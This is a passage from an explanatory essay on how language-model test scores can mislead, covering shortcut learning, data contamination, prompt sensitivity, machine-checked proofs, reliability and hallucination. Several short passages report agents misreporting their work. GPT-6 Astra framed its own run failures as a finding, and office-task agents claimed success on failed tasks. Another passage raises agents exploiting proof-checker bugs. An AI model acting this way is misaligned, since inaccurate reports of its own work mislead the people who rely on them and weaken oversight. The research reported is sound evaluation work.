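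BERT could learn the difference. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, it did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI, so the original failure came mostly from the training examples. But in one trial they left out the kind of pair in which a passive sentence does guarantee the second sentence, and BERT got every such pair wrong. It had probably learned from the other examples that a passive sentence means "no".

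Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, traced a program's surprisingly good test score to single words. Each question has a claim and a reason, and the program picks which of two assumptions connects them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

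BERT's best run scored 77 per cent, close to the 80 per cent scored by people without training in the task. Niven and Kao then removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two assumptions. Nobody can work out the right answer from the assumptions alone, but BERT still scored 71 per cent. This is partly because only one assumption contains the word "not" in 64 per cent of the questions, and that assumption is the right one in 61 per cent of those questions.

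To cancel such clues, Niven and Kao added a second version of every question with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the other assumption becomes the right one. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so a program that looks only at the assumptions must score exactly 50 per cent. BERT's average dropped to 50 per cent and its best run to 53.

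An earlier baseline was too weak to reveal this. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, included a 4-gram model that did no better than chance on the test questions, and took the results as a sign that looking at words and phrases cannot solve the task. But that model had learned from ordinary text, where nothing links "not" to the right answer, whereas BERT learned the link from the test's own training questions. A better check is to train a baseline on those questions with the essential part removed, because it can pick up any clues left in them by accident.

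### Test questions in the training text

A model can also score well because its training text contained the test questions. People post test questions on the web, and many tests use articles and books that are already online. Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text for eight-word runs from the tests. On average, 3.2 per cent of the runs in common prediction tests appeared there. When they removed every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, GPT-2's score fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent.

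GPT-3 learned from far more web text than earlier models. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from the data before training, but a bug left many of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, OpenAI made a "clean" version of each test by dropping every item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that more than half the items were suspect in a quarter of the tests. On most tests, GPT-3 scored about the same on the clean items as on the full set.

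Overlap between a test and the training data does not always reveal the answers. In three reading tests, more than 90 per cent of the items overlapped with the training data. In every overlap the researchers inspected, the training data contained the article but not the questions and answers. For a set of pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas, however, they found 132 of the puzzles themselves in the training text. Excluding the overlapping puzzles lowered the score by 2.6 per cent.

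Clean items may also be easier or harder than the rest, which would distort the comparison. A small model helps to check this because it has much less room to memorise. On a test about everyday physical tasks, GPT-3 scored three points lower on the clean items, but so did a model 25 times smaller. The suspect items were therefore probably just easier. Some doubt remains, since a search for shared runs of words misses paraphrased or translated questions.

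The usual remedy is to test with questions that did not exist when the training data ended. A program can generate them, as with the arithmetic problems given to GPT-3, or people can write new ones. OpenAI reported no scores for a handful of tests that were almost entirely in the training data, including several based on Wikipedia, because it could not make clean versions. The safest questions are ones nobody has answered yet, and by 2026 models were helping to answer some of them.

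### Changing the names and numbers

A new test question may be nearly the same as one the model has already read. Suppose a model has often read that Anna has 12 apples, gives away 5 and has 7 left. An evaluator can change the question so that Omar has 31 pears and gives away 14. A program that does the subtraction will answer 17, but one that has only learned the familiar story may answer 7 or give another answer that fits the wording. Comparing scores on the original and altered questions shows how much the original score depended on details that should not matter.

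Lengthening GPT-3's sums was a change of this kind, because the rule for adding stays the same as the numbers grow. Newer models do much better on short sums. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, on new three-digit additions generated by a program. The model got 98.3 per cent right with no examples in the prompt. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, had scored 34.2 per cent, also without examples. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5 to 100 per cent on simple additions for four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

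These scores alone do not rule out memorising. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a training set of trillions of tokens could have included many of them. But *Modular Arithmetic* also examined the networks' internals and found that they process digits in different positions, such as hundreds and units, along separate pathways. A network that works out the answer digit by digit would be expected to have such pathways, while recalling stored sums would not require them.

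### When the prompt hides the ability

Although the tests described so far can make a model look better than it is, a badly written prompt can make it look worse. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 34 to 80 per cent when the prompt included solved examples, with no change to the model's weights. GPT-2's summaries scored 15.0 without "TL;DR:" in the prompt and 21.4 with it.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in an ordinary passage indicates that the next word must be the last. For GPT-3, OpenAI therefore rewrote the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, with examples such as "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____", where the answer is "Bob".

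| Prompt for GPT-3 | Last words correct |
|---|---|
| The passage alone | 76.2% |
| Fill-in-the-blank, one example | 72.5% |
| Fill-in-the-blank, several examples | 86.4% |

The best prompt for a large model can be the wrong one for a small model. The prompt with several examples cut the smallest model's score by almost 20 per cent. So comparing two models with one prompt can favour either of them.

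After OpenAI let outside users try GPT-3 in 2020, some found that its arithmetic improved greatly when they wrote long numbers with commas, probably because GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens at irregular places and commas make the splits regular. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-3 scored near chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but users found a prompt that raised its score above 70 per cent.

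A failure under one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The model might have failed because of the wording, the lack of examples or the way the program sampled its tokens. Success is stronger evidence that it has the ability, if luck is an unlikely explanation. A model is unlikely to get a three-digit sum right by luck, but it could easily guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

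Searching for a better prompt creates the same problem as picking the best of ten samples. If a model only guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions and someone tries 20 different prompts, the best prompt will score about 59 per cent on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. If the prompt contains the answer, the score will also partly measure what its writer knows.

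Failure is stronger evidence when the attempts are more varied. GPT-3 failed to reverse words when given no examples, one example or 100, possibly because it processes text in tokens that often contain several letters. These failures are strong evidence that GPT-3 can't reverse words with prompts of that kind, but a prompt that spelled the words out letter by letter could have changed the result.

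### When a machine gives the verdict

For some tasks, a program checks the answer, so fluent writing doesn't affect whether it passes. Computer code is the most familiar example. A test runs the code on a given input and compares the result with the correct one. Code that looks professional fails if it gives the wrong result or doesn't run.

Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the tests are 3 and 5, then 2 and 9. A program that always returns the second number passes both but fails on 7 and 1. This shortcut is like the word-overlap one, and the remedy is similar. The evaluator keeps some tests hidden and adds inputs chosen to break likely shortcuts.

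A mathematical proof covers every case, and a computer can check one if it is written in a suitable language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, one such language, an author writes both a theorem's statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows.

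On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has about 17 million lines, far more than a person could read. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users certified it as correct on the basis of four checks:

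| Question | What could go wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | The code states some other theorem | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Parts are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The theorem it proves differs slightly | Two independent tools compared the theorems and found them identical |
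| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the checker lets a false step through | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it |

The first question matters because the kernel checks a proof only against the statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of that version. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true only because no number qualifies, and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

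Mismatches occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily believe that a machine had checked the main theorem. Three of the papers without Lean code contained a sign error that led to their retraction.

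*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. So Alpöge had to prove a statement that other people had already written.

Bugs in the checkers were a concern because AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner had seen no agent do this unless told to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, in response. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

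The mathematician Rubinstein also ran the checks on separate computers (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard assumptions. A third-party checker, written independently of Lean's kernel, went through 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results and found no errors. On 25 November a group that included Anthropic staff posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers also accepted.

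Most of the ways a task score can mislead do not apply to this result. Claude could draw on published theorems, but it could not have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had one. A shortcut would not be a problem, since any argument for the theorem is a proof if every step follows. The number of failed attempts does not affect whether the theorem is true, although it matters for estimating how often a model can be expected to succeed. The checks cannot establish how much of the work was Claude's and how much was Alpöge's.

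Machine checking does not make the proof readable. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, that tries to explain the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright, so the version a mathematician could follow was still incomplete after the machine-checked proof was finished.

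## Doing a task once and doing it reliably

A mathematician needs a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only once. If a model fails a thousand times and then finds a valid argument, a proof checker will accept it, and the failures waste only time and money. Most work has to be done reliably. Someone who gives a program a thousand tax returns needs nearly all of them to be right, and no proof checker will identify the wrong ones.

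Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated attempts and changed conditions. Neither the best of several attempts nor the average score measures it, because the best attempt leaves out the failures and the same average can come from very different patterns of success. Suppose two programs each try ten tasks three times. Program A always succeeds at the same five tasks and always fails at the other five, while Program B has an even chance of success on every attempt. Both can be expected to succeed on about half their attempts, but B's result on a given task can change from one attempt to the next.

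| Program | Average score | Expected share of tasks solved at least once | Expected share solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Program A is more useful to most people because they can learn which five tasks to give it, even though Program B looks better when judged by its best results.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80 per cent confidence in each, about 80 of them are right. Program B is perfectly calibrated if it reports a 50 per cent chance of success before every attempt, but it still succeeds only half the time. Calibration helps a user when confidence varies between answers, because the user can then check the doubtful ones first.

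### Long jobs and rare failures

If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. With 99 per cent per step, the figure is about 82 per cent. To finish the job 95 per cent of the time, a program has to get each step right about 99.74 per cent of the time, or fail no more than about once in 390 attempts.

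The steps of a real task are seldom independent. A program that misreads the request at the start may get everything after it wrong, yet do the whole job well whenever it reads the request correctly. In the extreme case, 95 per cent of runs are flawless and the other 5 per cent fail at every step, so each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and so does the whole job. At the opposite extreme, every run fails at exactly one step, and each step is the one that fails in one run out of 20. Each step again succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but the whole job never does.

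| Success rate of each step | 20-step job, lowest possible | Independent steps | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |

Multiplying the steps' chances of success is always correct if each is the chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. The cat generator's five draws gave 1/16 this way, but evaluators rarely have those figures. A program can also repair its own work. If it notices and fixes half of its failures, the failure rate per step falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the success rate for 20 independent steps rises from 36 to 60 per cent.

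The safest way to measure reliability is to run the whole task many times and count the failures. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, 300 independent attempts would all succeed about 4.9 per cent of the time, and a higher failure rate would make this rarer. So 300 successes out of 300 rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, when no attempt fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

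If a model completes a task 300 times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That may be too high. If the task is one step of a 20-step job, and each step independently fails 1 per cent of the time, 18 per cent of jobs will fail. To keep job failures to 5 per cent, each step could fail only about once in 390 attempts, and establishing that rate takes about 1,170 attempts without a failure. These limits apply only to conditions like those of the test. Three hundred attempts at one prompt don't show how often the model would fail on a differently worded prompt, and at temperature zero they amount to little more than one attempt because the output barely changes.

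### Mistakes that read like correct answers

When the order-1 cat generator writes "the cat sat on the cat ate the rat .", any reader can see the mistake. A strong model almost always writes well, so its mistakes, like the church merger in GPT-3's article, read the same as its correct answers.

Fluent output makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose 5 per cent of a program's 1,000 answers are wrong. If the wrong ones are gibberish, someone can throw out all 50 at a glance. If they read well, that person has to check all 1,000 answers, or 20 for each mistake. If the program improves until only 1 per cent are wrong, finding each mistake takes 100 checks. Fewer people will then bother to check, so the remaining mistakes are more likely to get through.

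Some fluent answers contain only true statements but leave out something important. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, describes a client named Anna who moved out of a condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would keep a tax break worth up to $250,000. But the break requires the seller to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, and the agent didn't mention that Anna will stop meeting this condition around the end of August 2027. If she relied on the answer and the sale was delayed past then, she could lose the whole tax break.

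Agents also misreport their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and someone who read only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt it.

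Zapier, whose software links other programs together, measures something similar on its own benchmark of office tasks. Its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives the share of failed tasks that the agent reported as successful, which was 72 per cent for Anthropic's Opus, 84 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 91 per cent for Google's Gemini. A report of success from these agents was weak evidence that they had completed the task.

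### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. They explain hallucinations partly by how models learn to predict text and partly by how models are tested.

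The first part shows that a model can learn to produce errors even from training text that contains none:

1. Divide the possible answers to a question into valid ones and errors. For a birthday, one date is valid and 364 are errors.
2. Imagine a yes-or-no test. It shows the right date half the time and a random wrong date the other half, and asks whether the date is right.
3. Any language model can take this test. The rule is to answer yes if the model gives the date a probability above 1/364, and no otherwise.
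4. A model that seldom generates wrong dates gives them little probability in total, so few of them can pass the cutoff. If it also matches human text, it must do well on the test.
5. Therefore, if nobody could do well on the test, a model that matches human text must often generate wrong dates.

In symbols, the argument gives

share of errors generated ≥ 2 × (error rate on the yes-or-no test) − (number of valid answers / number of errors) − δ.

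The last term, δ, is the gap between how often answers above the cutoff occur in human text and how often the model produces them. Training on next-token prediction pushes this gap towards zero.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, no method can beat guessing on the test, so the error rate on the test is one half. The formula then gives 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − δ, or about 99.7 per cent if δ is zero. This matches common sense, since a guessed birthday is right about once in 365 tries. The formula is more useful where a model can learn some information but not enough.

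To estimate how many birthdays a model can't learn from its training text, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Turing and Good's work on smoothing. The share of facts that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, a model that matches human text should answer at least about a fifth of birthday questions incorrectly.

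Other errors come from the limits of a model type. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should continue with "his mind". An order-2 generator bases its next word only on "out of" in both cases, so on an even mix of the two sentences it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

The second part of the explanation is about the further training companies do after a model has learned to predict text. This training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than admitting ignorance.

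Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to write "I don't know".

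*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends its analysis to models that reason at length or search for documents, because the analysis doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction. When a search finds nothing, the model still has to choose between guessing and saying it doesn't know.

The first part of the account is a theorem, but it applies only to models that match human text. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, and the formula allows this because the program's δ is large. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucinations are therefore avoidable, and the second part is meant to explain why finished models still produce them. It shows that guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty under ordinary grading, but not that grading is why any particular model guesses. A direct test would be to train copies of one model under both scoring rules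 and compare them.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a falsehood. *Innovation* (2026) examines Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, in which a fact is anything that the source of the training documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it can produce a statement absent from Wikipedia. A new and true theorem would count as a hallucination, while a mistake copied from Wikipedia would not. Any model that gives every token a nonzero probability would also hallucinate by definition. The 2025 account avoids most of these problems by sorting answers into valid ones and errors, but someone still has to decide which answers are valid.

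A more practical objection is that the account fits questions with one isolated answer, such as a birthday. The agent in Surge AI's example did not lack a fact of this kind, and penalties for wrong answers would have caught the missing deadline only if a grader had already listed it. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, thinks such cases are becoming typical. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he argues that the weak spots of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

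### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and whole jobs

The simplest way to measure reliability is to repeat the same task. Evaluators often report the share of tasks a system completes at least once in k attempts and the share it completes every time. As k grows, the first share rises and the second falls. A wide gap between them means the system behaves like program B. Repeating a question can also show that an answer was a guess, as with the three birthdays.

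Games are easy to repeat, so they are useful for measuring reliability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report how often models win Slay the Spire, a strategy game that a model plays by clicking on the screen. At the basic difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its runs, and other leading models won more than 90 per cent. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won only 17 per cent, while the best human players win an estimated 85 per cent. At that 17 per cent rate, GPT-6 Astra would have a 67 per cent chance of winning at least once in six attempts, and a video of that win would look much like an expert's.

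A steady total score is not enough to show that a system is reliable, so variation has to be measured task by task. Zapier reports that scores on its benchmark usually vary by less than 1 per cent between runs. But a program with a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 600 tasks would score within one percentage point of 5 per cent in about three runs out of four, even though it would fail about 19 of every 20 tasks it had solved in the previous run.

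Repeating one prompt tests only half of the definition of reliability. At temperature zero, the order-1 cat generator completes "the cat ate the" with "cat" every time, so it is consistent but always wrong. The order-2 generator always writes "rat", which is right, but given "the cat ate a", it has no row for "ate a" and stops. To test reliability under changed conditions, an evaluator words each task in several ways with the same meaning and compares the results. If a model succeeds ten times out of ten with two wordings and never with a third, its average is 67 per cent, but a user who chooses the third wording will see it fail every time. GPT-3's scores often changed this much when users found better prompts.

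Other evaluators grade a whole job as one unit. On Zapier's benchmark, an agent passes a task only if it satisfies every check, so one that satisfies nine of ten scores zero. Zapier uses the share of checks satisfied only for diagnosis. This is harsh on a single task, but it fits the needs of a user who wants the job finished.

ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, extends this to a full day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days (39 out of 56) and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4 per cent. Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20 per cent. If the nine hours were independent and equally hard, Fable 5.2's hourly success rate would be about 96 per cent, and that of a model completing 20 per cent of the days would be about 84 per cent. A difference of about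 12 percentage points per hour would then become a difference of about 50 points over the day.

Paid freelance work has been harder still. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on real projects from freelance websites. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and the best figure was still under 5 per cent in mid-2026. Those results predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, so they are already out of date.

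### Would a maintainer merge it?

Code that passes every test may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. In open source, these maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. All the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, and the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. If that held for an agent that scored 60 per cent, only about 30 per cent of its attempts would be fit to merge.

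METR does not present this as a fixed limit on the agents' ability, because the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would. The result shows how far a test score can overstate the value of a single attempt made without help.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the original version in June, and *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) followed on 27 October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and also wrote the grading criteria. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

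FrontierCode prompts deliberately omit some requirements that an agent can reasonably infer from the request and the existing code. Cognition calls these criteria "thoroughness". For example, a prompt might identify a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and the agent has to find and fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose prompt lists the cases that the hidden tests cover and requires the new program to run at least 5,000 times faster than the old one.

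The second version has 43 per cent more blocking criteria, and its model solutions change 89 per cent more lines of code than those of version 1.1. The scores fell for all eight models that Cognition compared, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Newer version (2.0) | Older version (1.1) | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
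| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Less than 11 points separated these five models on the older version, but the gap is almost 28 points on the newer one, which has larger tasks and stricter standards. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

A score of 45.5 per cent could come from perfect work on fewer than half the tasks and zero on the rest, or from middling work on most of them, so it is not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Cognition sells a coding agent itself, and it shows each model at its best setting for reasoning effort, which favours every model slightly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside review of the previous version, gave the verdict "Not enough info".

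A maintainer's approval is a better standard than a set of tests, but it can also be wrong. In 80 per cent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the upstream project accepted, often because reviewers found cases that the accepted change had missed. In one task, an automated audit found a security hole in the accepted code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

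### Epoch AI's own work

In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch AI tested AI agents on tasks from its staff's jobs. The researcher Anson Ho counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use in practice, and the agents failed every task. One agent moved part of an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack but had trouble with the footnotes.

Epoch AI turned this into a larger test in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without help. Staff graded the results against the criteria they use for human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting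 65 per cent of the criteria on average.

Hong and colleagues count a 65 per cent result as a failed task, because Epoch AI would reject the work or send it back for revision. The result also doesn't mean that the models did 65 per cent of the work, since they may have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, they proposed promising research directions but were worse at turning them into experiments. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it produced a cluttered chart, even though it had many examples to follow.

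The second round, published on 17 November, tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

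A model can meet 82 per cent of the criteria on average and still complete no tasks. If a task had ten criteria and a model met each one 82 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time. Given 11 such tasks, it would fail all of them about one time in five.

The absence of any success is weaker evidence than it sounds. First, 11 failures in 11 attempts rule out only success rates above about 24 per cent on tasks of that kind, at 95 per cent confidence. Second, Epoch AI had removed a simple charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now uses AI for part of that work. Removing tasks that models can already do makes it more likely that models will fail at everything left.

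The gap between the two leading models is more surprising, because they roughly tie on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. Hong and colleagues give reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the tests. In the October round, models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that requires judgement.

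With so few tasks and one attempt at each, chance could account for part of the 17 points. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points. The ranking can also depend on which tasks are chosen. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but called it bad at software engineering. The Epoch AI result is good evidence that an index of benchmarks can hide large differences on a particular kind of work, but weaker evidence about which model is better in general.

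The models in Epoch AI's November round also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent can only fix the failures it recognises, so this limits how much safer it can make a long job by checking each step. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", reports a similar weakness. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

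## Whether fluency or task success shows understanding

Even if a system performed every task perfectly, that would not settle whether it understood the work. Asking whether a system understands can mean several different things. For example, a text generator that uses a table of counts could produce the line "487 + 356 = 843" by copying it from a web page, a program could produce it by adding the columns, and an accountant could write it to tell a client what is due.

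| Source of the line | Is it correct? | How did it come about? | Does the writer mean anything by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of counts | Yes | Copying | No |
| Adding program | Yes | Calculation | No |
| Accountant | Yes | Calculation | Yes, that the client owes £843 |

Anyone can check whether a program's sum is correct, but to find out how the program produced it, an evaluator has to change the numbers or look inside the program. A benchmark scores only the output, as *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) stresses, so two systems that work differently get the same score unless it includes a question that only one of them answers correctly. Whether the program means anything by what it writes depends partly on what meaning is, and the best-known argument against language models starts with that question.

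### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Their argument has five steps:

1. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. It consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the intent that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand e is to work out i.
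3. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so its training contains the e's without the i's.
4. The e's alone do not carry enough information to work out the pairs.
5. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

Speakers often mean more than the dictionary meaning of their words. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand tucked inside the coat.

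Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and, by finding patterns in the messages, learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A accepts this. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot give useful advice. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

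The story predicts that the octopus's behaviour will sooner or later give it away, but the five steps make a claim of principle, which implies nothing about any test score. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticises later papers for citing the principle as if Bender and Koller had measured how well certain models perform.

The prediction has had mixed success. Bender and Koller count abstract worlds, such as bank accounts, among the things language can be about, so arithmetic is a fair test. GPT-3, which learned only from text, got most three-digit sums right without having memorised them. It failed on most five-digit sums, which is the kind of failure one would expect from the story.

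The claim about what is possible in principle is harder to test. In 2020 some programs were learning to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any example translations. Bender and Koller acknowledge that high accuracy from such programs would seem to contradict their claim, but add that it might instead mean accurate translation does not require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted this way, no test result counts against the claim.

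### Replies to the premises

One reply is that step 2 builds the conclusion into the definition of understanding. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if understanding means linking words to things outside language, a system that receives only words fails by definition. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the psychologist Lupyan instead takes competence to be the ability to use language. Lupyan gives the example of a five-year-old who uses language very well but cannot diagram a sentence, and argues that a model's failure to do so should not count against it either. On this view, competence is shown by doing things with words, such as working out what people think or getting them to cooperate.

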